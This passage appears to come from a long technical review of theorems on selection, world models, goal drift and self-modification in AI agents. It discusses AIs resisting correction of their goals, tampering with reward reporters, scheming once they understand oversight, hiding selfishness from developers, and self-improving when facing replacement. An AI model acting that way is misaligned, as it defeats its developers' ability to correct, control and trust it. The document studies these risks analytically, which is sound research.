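But an agent that considers offers one at a time can miss gains. Suppose one offer would add 3 to speed and take 1 from safety, and a later offer would do the reverse. The agent refuses both, although accepting both would have raised each score by 2. It would have done better to decide in advance how much speed is worth how much safety. If an agent can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the utilities, although the weights may depend on the agent's starting point. An agent that plans its whole policy in advance may therefore look much like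 one with a single utility function.

If the result applies to AI systems, a model of selection on goals would have to track several utilities and the balance between them, rather than a single number. The result doesn't determine how many utilities there are or which outcomes score highly on each.

### Whether the theorems assume too much

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more general objection in a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must behave like a maximiser of expected utility or else follow dominated strategies, although people cite coherence theorems as proof of this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a utility function from their four conditions, but they didn't show that an agent that breaks one will follow a dominated strategy.

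Money pumps are supposed to put agents with incoherent preferences at a disadvantage, but Thornley argues that they fail to do so when preferences are merely incomplete. An agent's preferences are incomplete if there are options that it neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A, which would leave it worse off than when it started. But it can avoid this, without completing its preferences, by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A+ for B, it may keep B but may not take A.

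A defender of coherence could reply that such an agent still misses gains like those from the two offers, and that selection could penalise it for this. But the argument then depends on how often such offers arise and how much they are worth.

In the comments on *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth himself wrote that the existing theorems have "major problems in their implicit assumptions", and that this is the main reason they fail for real agents, especially humans. He accepts that if evolution selects for undominated agents, and undominated agents maximise expected utility, then evolution selects for maximisers. But people don't have utility functions, so he blames the assumptions and proposes looking for theorems with better ones.

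One reviewer lists three of the assumptions: preferences are complete, they don't depend on the path an agent took to its present position, and they don't change over time. The third is a serious limitation for studying goal drift, because a theorem that assumes fixed preferences can't describe how they change.

A reviewer of Wentworth's proposal reported seeing little research on selection theorems in the couple of years after it appeared, and suggested that the problem might be too hard for the field at that stage. The reviewer still valued the proposal for one lesson, that any argument from coherence should reduce to a claim about selection.

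### What a capable agent must know about its environment

More recent theorems start from what an agent can do instead of from rules about its preferences. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 was a forerunner. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. This is weaker than the claim people often cite the theorem to prove, that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it.

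Levine uses a thermostat to explain what a stronger result would need. If someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat will make a cold room colder. An agent that kept the room warm despite such changes would have to keep track of what causes what.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a version of this claim for an agent that makes one decision in an environment where variables affect one another. An experimenter can alter these variables or hide some of them, and tells the agent about each change. If the agent's choices stay close to the best possible under all such changes, those choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success.

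The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. For example, suppose one treatment can cure only type 1 patients, another can cure only type 2 patients, and the agent doesn't know which type it is treating. The experimenter gradually raises the probability of type 1. If an optimal agent switches to the first treatment when this probability reaches 40%, the two treatments must be equally likely to cure the patient at that point. The second treatment's cure rate among type 2 patients must therefore be two-thirds of the first's among type 1 patients. By repeating such tests, the experimenter can recover the rest of the causal model.

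The 2025 theorem concerns agents that carry out sequences of tasks. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal can have several steps and can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth is its number of steps. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

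Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method uses goals that work like bets. For example, the agent must turn a stiff valve 100 times and can succeed in either of two ways. It can move left at the start and have the valve open at most k times, or move right and have it open more than k times. Its opening move shows which outcome it considers likelier. If it moves right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onwards, the valve opens about 30% of the time. Where P is 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

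| Depth of goals | Success relative to the best possible | Largest error in P |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 90% | 0.24 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 0.07 |

An agent that can sometimes achieve very long goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it usually fails. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about these probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent whose goals concern only the next moment, so such an agent doesn't need a world model.

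They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became competent at longer goals.

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan, or where in the network the information is.

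### From perfect views to partial ones

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and meets the standard on every goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this work to agents that see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, March 2026) also allows for random choices and requires good performance only on average.

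Nayebi gives the agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Regret here is the fraction by which the agent's chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance. Let m be the distance between the event's probability and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent takes the wrong side. Then

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the event has a probability of 0.8, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 chooses the wrong side 4% of the time. An agent with low regret must distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, except when the odds are close to even.

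A similar calculation shows why the agent needs a memory. Suppose it stands in front of one of two identical doors. One is unlocked with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and only a sign earlier in the corridor showed which was which. An agent that has forgotten the sign must bet the same way at both doors. Either way, it wins half its bets on average when it could have won 80%, so its average regret is 0.375. Any agent that does better must remember something about the sign.

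Bets at even odds don't reveal a full world model, because an agent bets the same way whether an event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known chances of winning.

Different tests require different internal structure. If the right bet depends on which of several hidden regimes is in force, the agent's memory must track the regime. Nayebi compares persistent variables of this kind to basic functions of emotion, without claiming that the agent feels anything. He stresses that these requirements depend on the tasks, since no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that the tests never reward.

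### Why a world model does not fix a goal

The regime-tracking result requires an agent to know which choices currently succeed, but it doesn't establish what the agent wants. For example, a language model trained under two graders with opposite standards might have to work out which one applied, whether it cared about approval, about doing the task as the grader intended, or about gaining power later.

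Another reason these theorems don't constrain goals is that they take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older procedures. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method recovers a world model from a policy and a goal, so the experimenter must already know the goal. Levine notes that behaviour can't reveal both the goal and the world model without further assumptions.

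The same world model can serve almost any goal. Richens and Everitt point out that the causal model their agents must learn can be used to find good policies for any objective that depends on the environment's variables. So if selection favours accurate models, it favours something that both an honest assistant and a schemer need.

Nayebi proves that two agents with very low regret on the same tests must have equivalent memories, assuming that neither remembers anything beyond what the tests require. Equivalent memories would leave less room for the agents' goals to differ. However, an agent that also kept a plan for use after deployment would break this assumption, and the theorem does not show that selection would remove the plan.

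The newer theorems may still matter for estimates of scheming, because scheming requires an AI to understand its situation. If developers train agents to succeed at long tasks in environments that include oversight and deployment, the agents may have to learn how oversight and deployment work. In that case, the theorems support the view that capable agents will have the knowledge needed to scheme, but they do not show whether any of these agents will have a reason to scheme.

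### An end state without a rate

These theorems describe agents that have already reached some standard of performance. The reviewer who listed the assumptions of coherence theorems considers this a strength and compares it with the mathematics of sorting. Any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to n log n in the worst case. The proof doesn't depend on the details of the program or computer, so the bound holds for every such method on any machine. Similarly, a selection theorem can cover systems nobody has built yet, because it depends only on what selection rewards, not on how selection works.

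However, such a theorem doesn't describe how training produces the agent. Suppose one training method produces an agent that meets the conditions of the 2025 theorem after a million steps, another needs a trillion, and a third never produces one. The theorem applies equally to the first two agents, and a developer can't use it to work out which method is which. It gives no rate of change, no sequence of stages, and no probability that training will reach the end state. In the experiment where a mouse looked for cheese, agents went through a stage of heading for the corner, and a theorem about agents that always find the cheese wouldn't apply to one whose training stopped at that stage. Theorems about how a population changes, such as Harris's on whether fitness converges, are a separate kind of result.

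Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, show what a model gains when it includes the process. In their model, an AI agent has two objectives, to complete its task and to follow a rule of conduct, and many copies of it face the same choice between them. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it reproduce. Suppose it rewards the task 80% of the time, and each successful copy leaves two copies. Over ten generations, eight of which reward the task, a population grows as follows:

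| Share of copies choosing the task | Size after ten generations, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 0 |

The population grows fastest when its choices match how often the environment rewards each action. A single copy would do best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the mixture. But if every copy chooses the task, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

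This also complicates the argument that selection favours expected-utility maximisers. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a random mixture of two actions to both of them, because the mixture's expected utility is an average of theirs. Yet selection here favours copies that choose at random. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the best mixture can change if copies don't all face the same conditions or if failure isn't always fatal.

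The model gives a growth rate for every way of dividing choices between the two objectives, so it can predict how quickly one population will outgrow another. But the objectives are fixed from the start, and selection only changes how often the agent serves each one.

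## Agents that can rewrite their own goals

In the models described so far, something outside the agent, such as a reward, a developer's test or a changeable environment, determines which variants spread. An agent that can edit its own program might also choose what it becomes. People call the results of both processes "goal drift", but the two processes need different mathematics.

An agent that chooses a change to itself compares its possible future versions by its present standards. Selection among agents favours whichever agents leave more successors, however the differences between them arose. Suppose a memory error makes one of a thousand copies of a program reproduce 10% faster than the rest. If its descendants inherit the error, they will outnumber all the others after 73 rounds, although no copy decided to change. In the Price equation, this growth belongs to the selection term,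 while a change that a single agent deliberately makes to itself belongs to the transmission term.

We may therefore learn little about one process from an argument about the other. Even if we proved that no agent would choose a new goal, a population's goals could still change through errors that happen to help their carriers spread. Agents that checked their successors for errors could make this rarer but not prevent it entirely.

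### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

The best-known argument about whether an agent would choose to change its own goal is in Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008). An agent judges actions by how well they serve its present goal, and replacing that goal is itself an action. A future version with a different goal would work towards something else, making the present goal less likely to be achieved, so the agent should reject the replacement. Omohundro calls this tendency a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless designers counteract it.

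He expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions, but allows for exceptions that would want to change theirs. A participant in a forum discussion described one such case. An agent wants paperclips, but its utility function also gives −10,000 to any future in which someone prints a certain long string of random characters. Nobody would print the string by chance, but an adversary who read the utility function might threaten to print it.

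Suppose the paperclips are worth 100 and there is a 2% chance that an adversary prints the string. Keeping the odd preference then has an expected value of 100 − 200 = −100. If the agent deletes it, adversaries lose their reason to print the string, and the expected value is close to 100. Changing the agent's utility function therefore has a higher expected value, as measured by its current utility function, than keeping it.

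### Three ways to value a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, and found agent designs for which the argument fails. At each step, their agent takes an action and chooses the utility function, or the whole policy, that it will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts future utility by a factor of γ per step, so a constant utility of c per step has a total discounted value of c/(1 − γ).

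A designer must decide which utility function the agent uses to score future events and which policy the agent expects will choose its future actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three designs. Below, hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, uₜ is the agent's current utility function, and each sum starts at the current step t.

| Agent | Value it assigns to a plan | How it predicts its future actions |
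|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Expected Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ) | Its present policy stays in charge |
| Ignorant | Expected Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) | Its present policy stays in charge |
| Realistic | Expected Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) | Each new policy takes over once the agent adopts it |

A hedonistic agent scores each event with the utility function it will have just afterwards. An ignorant agent uses its current function but overlooks how a modification would change its behaviour. A realistic agent uses its current function and predicts what its modified self will do.

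Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with "return 1", which gives every outcome the maximum score. To put numbers on the decision, suppose the agent plays one game per step, a win is worth 1 and any other result 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent wins 60% of its games while it cares about winning. After the switch, all moves look equally good to it, and it wins 5%. The switch doesn't affect its play in the current game.

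If the agent keeps its utility function, all three designs give a value of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If it switches, the hedonistic agent counts every game as 1, including the current one, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60% of its games, so its total is still 6. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the current game and 0.9 × 0.05/0.1 = 0.45 from the rest, for a total of 1.05.

| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of switching | Decision |
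|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 | Keeps |

Any agent that switches will win games worth only 1.05, whatever it expected. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to "return 1" is optimal for every hedonistic agent, whatever its initial utility function. In the worst case, such an agent would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its maximum score. The danger for an ignorant agent is accidental damage, because it cannot tell a harmless edit from a ruinous one.

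### When self-modification is harmless

Their main theorem concerns realistic agents. It holds that at every later step the agent's action will be as good, by its original utility function, as the action its original policy would have taken. It needs several conditions:

- The agent starts with a perfectly optimal policy.
- The agent knows what each modification would do to its future behaviour.
- Its utility function doesn't reward or punish modifications as such.
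- Its observations depend on what it does in the world, and never directly on what it has changed inside itself.

The proof goes one step at a time, by contradiction. Suppose the agent chose optimally but picked a new policy that would act worse than the original after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, the new policy would have lower expected utility than the original, so the choice could not have been optimal.

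The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that this result also holds for ignorant agents, since an agent that sees no gain in a harmful edit will not make it. Their own theorem covers realistic agents however they break ties.

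The agent with the odd preference about a string of characters is not a counterexample, because the adversary responds to the agent's utility function, so the agent's observations depend directly on its internal changes. Excluding such cases is a serious restriction, since people and other AIs may well be able to inspect an advanced system and treat it differently depending on its goals.

"Harmless" also means harmless by the agent's original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist for the same reason that it refuses "return 1". If they wanted it to learn a better utility function over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess agent could keep its utility function and still tamper with the program that reports who won.

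### Agents that make small mistakes

No real system chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this condition. Their ε-optimiser is an agent whose choices have an expected value at most ε below the best available. If it can modify itself, then by step t its expected loss from that step onwards may be as large as

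min[ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)]

The second term is the most that any agent can obtain, so the possible loss grows exponentially until it reaches that maximum. It grows because of discounting. Seen from the start, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε now will also tolerate a much larger one later.

Suppose a chess agent could win every game, which would be worth 10 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Its tolerance is 0.1, or 1% of that value. At each step it hands control to a new policy. The first 44 policies win their games, and every policy from step 45 onwards loses on purpose. Valued from the start, the lost games are worth 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so the plan is within the tolerance. With the same 1% tolerance and a γ of 0.99, the agent could not begin losing every game before step 460. Tětek and colleagues use a similar chain of policies to show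 that their bound is nearly exact.

They also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or too strong a preference for the near future. The worst-case loss from these errors stays constant over time and is the same whether or not the agent can modify itself. With γ at 0.9, the bounds work out as follows:

| Imperfection | Bound | Step 1 | Step 21 | Step 45 |
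|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.1 below the best | min[ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)] | 0.1 | 0.82 | 10 |
| Utility wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Predicted probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

An agent that perfectly optimises a slightly wrong utility function has no reason to make that function worse, so the initial error doesn't grow. But if an agent has the right utility function and chooses slightly carelessly, its errors can grow.

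These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would decline so fast. They also compare the self-modifying agent with one that can't modify itself and stays within ε of the best at every step. The comparison depends heavily on that last assumption, because without it a fixed policy that takes the step number into account could also start losing on purpose at step 45.

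Whether the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the discount reflects what everyone concerned wants, the lost games matter little by their own standards. But if the designers care about the long run and added the discount only to make planning easier, an agent that looks almost perfect at the start can become useless to them.

The bound also measures lost utility, which doesn't always indicate a changed goal. In the chess example, the policies change but the utility function stays the same. An observer who first saw the agent at step 50 might conclude that it had acquired the goal of losing or had forgotten how to play.

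### What the proofs take for granted

Both papers stipulate that the agent has a utility function, which lets them define drift exactly. The two raters who disagreed about how much a system wants X would not have that problem here, because they could check whether the function was the same before and after a change. They would need to inspect the function itself rather than infer it from behaviour, since any ordinary policy is optimal for some utility function, as Everitt and colleagues note.

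It is doubtful that a trained network has any part that plays this role. Belrose and Pope argue that an AI's "goal" is only a description of its learned habits. If this is right, the theorems still hold for the agents they describe, but nobody can apply them to a network without first finding something in it that corresponds to u.

Herd, Read and colleagues describe in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* how goals may change through learning, without any decision to change them. In motivation drift, the agent's preferences change, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. This happens in people partly because things that predict a reward become rewarding too, so someone who first wanted money for what it buys may come to want it for its own sake. In representation drift, the goal stays the same but the agent's understanding of it changes; for example, someone who wants to protect pets may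 decide that cows count as pets.

Fixing an agent's goal in its code can address motivation drift, but it makes representation drift more dangerous. Herd and colleagues mention an agent meant to maximise the number of diamonds, which may misapply its definition of a diamond once it learns about quarks. Everitt's model avoids this problem because its utility function applies directly to the record of actions and observations, without intermediate concepts. Nobody knows how to write such a function for human happiness, so a practical system would have to rely on learned concepts, which further learning could change.

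People seem to have some protection against representation drift because their values spread by association. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor, because helping the poor has become valuable in itself and no longer depends on the belief that first supported it. But building an AI this way to reduce representation drift would leave it more open to motivation drift, and perhaps also to motivation hacking, in which an agent deliberately edits its own motivations to make them easier to satisfy.

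Herd and colleagues agree that an agent designed like Everitt's realistic one should refuse to hack its motivations, but doubt that the design is practical. The agent has to predict the state of the world that each option would lead to and score it by its present goals. People do this for only some decisions, probably because it takes so much computation, and otherwise rely on learned estimates of what is worth doing. An agent that relies on such estimates can value something as vague as "a new source of pleasure", which might make hacking attractive even by its present standards. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses quick estimates to direct its thoughts and makes full predictions before it acts.

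### Whether drift has a direction

Even if goals change, they need not tend towards anything in particular. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online essay that accompanies a book on AI risk, predicts that a self-modifying AI will eventually reach a "reflective equilibrium", where its core preferences hardly change. An AI that wants to bake 300-metre cheesecakes can see that wanting them leads to more of them, so it has no reason to want anything else. But the essay also predicts many accidents along the way, with small early differences leading to very different final goals, so it forecasts no particular endpoint.

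The example of the odd preference comes from a forum discussion about whether the "convergent rationality thesis" is true. This is the idea that capable agents will tend to remove their own irrationalities. One participant imagined an agent with an unshakeable built-in belief that 51 is prime. If the agent designed a successor, it would have no reason to build in the belief, because it would expect any intelligent system to work out that 51 is prime. The successor would then discover that 51 is 3 × 17. The participant knew of no formal argument for the thesis but allowed that one might exist.

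The example also concerns a belief, and correcting a false belief doesn't change the agent's goal. Another participant had claimed that no systematic force acts on an AI's top-level goals, but listed possible exceptions. Inconsistent goals may compete until some win. An agent may delete a self-defeating preference. If AIs reproduce, selection will favour goals that help them do so. AIs that write their successors may prefer goals that are easy to program and debug. Random changes should favour goals that many different programs would implement.

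That last effect is easy to formalise. Suppose nine of an agent's ten possible programs pursue X and the other pursues Y, and an accident replaces the current program with one of the ten, each equally likely. The agent then has a 90% chance of pursuing X, whatever it pursued before. Drift therefore favours X, even without any choice or selection. But the 90% figure depends on giving each program equal weight, so applying it to real systems raises the same problem of choosing a measure that affects the counting argument for scheming.

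Everitt and colleagues' result about hedonistic agents is another formal argument that goals drift in a particular direction. Whatever utility function such an agent begins with, "return 1" is an optimal replacement. However, the result depends on the agent's design, and a realistic agent offered the same choice would keep its original utility function. Predicting a trained AI's drift this way would require knowing which value function, if any, describes how it makes decisions about itself.

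### Metagoals

Designers might also try to control drift by giving an agent a goal about its goals. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes two kinds of "metagoal" for artificial general intelligence. One directs a system towards a state where its top-level goals stay roughly constant as it modifies itself. The other lets the goals change, but only gradually. Goertzel doubts that making part of the system unchangeable would work, because the other parts would often adapt in ways that bypass it.

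He represents a system by a probability distribution over its possible states, and self-modification by a function F that turns one distribution into the next. He relies on the contraction mapping theorem for goal stability. If F always shrinks the distance between two distributions to at most c times what it was, for some fixed c below 1, then applying F repeatedly leads to a single distribution that F leaves unchanged. With c at 0.8, for example, two systems that start a distance of 1 apart will be at most 0.11 apart after ten rounds of self-modification and 0.012 apart after twenty.

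A contraction brings every starting point to the same fixed point, so in the basic theorem the final state doesn't depend on the system's original goals. The goals eventually become stable, but they may first move far from what the designers intended. To preserve the original goals, the designers would have to make sure that the fixed point matched them.

For gradual change, Goertzel also uses versions of Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point under weaker conditions but doesn't provide a general method for finding it. He calls his treatment "semi-formal", only sketches the proofs, and doesn't expect the problem to have a fully general and realistic solution. The theorems are standard mathematics, but a demonstration that some actual system's self-modification meets their conditions is missing, as is a way to measure the distance between two sets of goals. Goertzel also considers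 systems that gradually change how they measure that distance, which would make it even harder for an outside observer to tell whether the goals had changed slowly.

### Whether an AI would want an improved successor

Salib argues in a May 2024 paper that agents that protect their goals may have reason to avoid improving themselves. An AI that creates a more capable successor has the same problem as a human developer, because the successor may end up with different goals and enough power to pursue them at its creator's expense.

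Training an AI and its successor on the same objective would not guarantee that they value the same things. Salib imagines an AI rewarded for making paperclips that has come to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a successor on the same objective, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor does better on the training objective, but by the first AI's standards it wastes metal. Even an exact copy could be a rival if each values only the metal it bends itself.

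A realistic agent that is unsure what a modification will do faces a similar decision. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 60 units of its goal by doing nothing, 100 by building a successor that shares the goal, and none by building one that doesn't. It should build the successor only if the chance that the successor will share its goal is above 60%. But if its developers are about to replace it, so that it expects to achieve only 10 units by doing nothing, a chance above 10% is enough. Salib's conclusion is therefore strongest for an AI whose position is secure.

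Whether an AI will improve itself also depends on the order in which AIs acquire certain abilities. An AI will do so if it gains the ability before it understands the risk, or if it already knows how to give a successor its own goals. Salib thinks AIs will most likely learn to recognise the risk first, then to improve themselves, and only later to align their successors. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

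Salib's talk of goals can be read as metaphor, so his argument requires only an AI that behaves as if it had a goal to protect. But the AI must also estimate whether its successor would behave as if it had the same goal. Salib assumes that learned goals are spread across billions of parameters in a form that neither humans nor AIs can yet read. If so, the AI would have the same difficulty as the two raters.

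AIs might improve themselves even if individual AIs were reluctant to, since an AI that held back could lose out to others that didn't. Salib replies that AIs may be better than people at cooperating to avoid such races, and cites recent work in algorithmic game theory. But the cooperation would have to be nearly complete. If a few lines of AIs gained resources by improving themselves, selection would favour willingness to self-improve, even if most AIs had chosen not to.

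## Evolution among AI systems that design their successors

If AI systems compete for users, money and computing power, the successful ones will shape later generations, whatever any single system prefers. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this competition will probably favour selfish AIs. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, retention and differences in fitness. Hendrycks expects variation because companies, armies and individuals will want different agents for different work. Retention means that later versions resemble earlier ones, and developers ensure this by adapting existing models and reusing designs and data. Fitness differs if some designs spread further than others.

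One of Hendrycks's examples compares an agent told never to break the law with an agent told only not to get caught. The second has more options, so it should do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and detection is unlikely. Competitors will then copy the more profitable design. Hendrycks expects deception and power-seeking to spread in the same way, and quickly, since several generations of AIs could pass in a few minutes.

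Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, with or without selfish intent. This makes selfishness observable, but it also makes part of his conclusion true by definition, because selection always favours behaviour that increases propagation. His substantive claim is that this behaviour will harm people. Neither Lewontin's conditions nor the Price equation, which he cites in support, establishes this, because both apply equally well to a population that is becoming more helpful.

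### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. When people control reproduction, the result depends on what they want. An army might want lethal AIs, so an AI "domesticated" in this sense need not be safe. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts with Lewontin's broad definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, which no intelligent agent directs.

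Competition between companies might still produce an outcome that no company intended. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines also compete, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments set standards. They grant that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well than they understand aeroplanes. But early breeders chose which animals to breed without understanding inheritance, so selection can be deliberate even when the selectors don't know how a trait arises. The comparison is less reassuring about hidden traits, because a breeder can see that a dog bites, while a developer may not be able to see how a model will behave after release.

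An AI that understands how developers choose between models could also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the AI is already selfish. For evolution to explain the selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing it and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

They do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources, which they compare to domestic animals going feral. *Evolvable AI*, a research paper abstract in The Living Library, makes a similar distinction. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. According to the abstract, biology and decades of experiments with digital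 organisms show that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

### Programs on a tree

Harris's April 2026 theory concerns a case between breeding and wild evolution, in which AIs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each program gets. The possible programs form an infinite tree, with the first program at the root and branches leading from each program to the successors it might design. A lineage in this tree can never return to an earlier program, whereas biological models often allow a population to return to an earlier type through reverse mutations. A program may design a copy of itself, but the copy counts as a new program further along the tree.

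The model has two main ingredients. The design matrix Q describes what the AIs do. Its entry Qₘₙ is the fraction of program n's offspring that have design m, so the entries for each n add up to 1. People don't control Q. They control the fitness function f, which gives the number of offspring per unit of each program. If yₙ(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, then

yₘ(t + 1) = Σₙ Qₘₙ fₙ yₙ(t)

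For example, if a program has a fitness of 2 and gives 70% of its offspring one design and 30% another, each unit of it leaves 1.4 units of the first design and 0.6 of the second. The population grows by a factor equal to its mean fitness, and a program's share is its amount divided by the total. In the Price equation, people determine the selection term through f, and the AIs determine the transmission term through Q.

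### How fast a lineage grows

A program's lineage consists of the program and all its descendants. Let Zₙ(s) be the size of the lineage s generations after it starts with one unit of program n. The lineage exponent is its long-run growth factor per generation:

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Suppose two lineages start with equal shares, and one grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation while the other grows by 1.1. The faster one holds about 70% of the population after 10 generations and 99% after 50. The slower one keeps growing, but its share tends to zero.

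When a lineage's mean fitness varies over time, its exponent is the geometric mean of those values. If mean fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 1.25, but the exponent is 1, because each halving cancels a doubling. A lineage that grows steadily by a factor of 1.1 will therefore replace it. In some lineages the geometric mean never settles, for example when periods of fitness 1 and fitness 2 alternate and each period is far longer than all earlier ones combined. Harris then uses upper and lower limits instead of a single exponent. A group of programs with a higher upper limit than the rest of the population will repeatedly come close to 100% of the population, but it may never take over permanently.

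A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's whole lineage is part of the ancestor's. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which the first program has a fitness of 1. Half of each program's offspring are fitter than it and half are less fit, by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. A program that steps down in the first generation has a fitness of 1/2, and its descendants can approach 1 but never reach it, while descendants of a program that steps up can approach 2. The share of the lineage that first stepped down therefore shrinks to zero, however good its later designs are, and in the long run only the branch that steps up every time survives.

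A program's own fitness may therefore be a poor guide to the success of its lineage. In a related effect that biologists call "survival of the flattest", a population on a low but broad fitness peak outgrows one on a high but narrow peak, because mutations do less harm on the broad peak. Harris gives a formula for bell-shaped peaks. With ten dimensions of variation and a mutation variance of 0.01 in each, the long-run growth factor is 0.41 for a peak of height 2 and variance 0.1, and 1.09 for a peak of height 1.8 and variance 1.

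### Why fitness can fall

Selection raises mean fitness only if the successors of fit programs are fit too. Suppose half the population has a fitness of 2 but designs successors with a fitness of 0.5, while the other half has a fitness of 1 and copies itself. In the next generation, descendants of the fitter programs make up two-thirds of the population, and mean fitness falls from 1.5 to 0.67. The Price equation splits this change of −0.83 into +0.17 from selection and −1 from transmission.

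One way to limit such losses is to require that at least a fraction η (eta) of every program's offspring be as fit as their parent. Harris calls this η-preservation. The geometric mean of the population's fitness then can't stay below ηf* in the long run, where f* is the highest reachable fitness, or the limit that reachable programs approach. This is a weak guarantee, since with η at 0.1 the floor is a tenth of f*.

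η-preservation also does not force mean fitness to settle. In one of Harris's examples, each program in a main line has a fitness of 1, and a fraction η of its offspring are copies of the next program in the line. The rest go to side branches, which have a fitness of 0 in even generations and some value b in odd ones. On each side branch, a fraction η of the offspring keep their parent's fitness, and the others are sterile. If η and b are both 0.5, the population's mean fitness eventually alternates forever between 0.4 and 0.625, with a geometric mean of 0.5, exactly equal to the floor.

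### Locked copies and the convergence theorem

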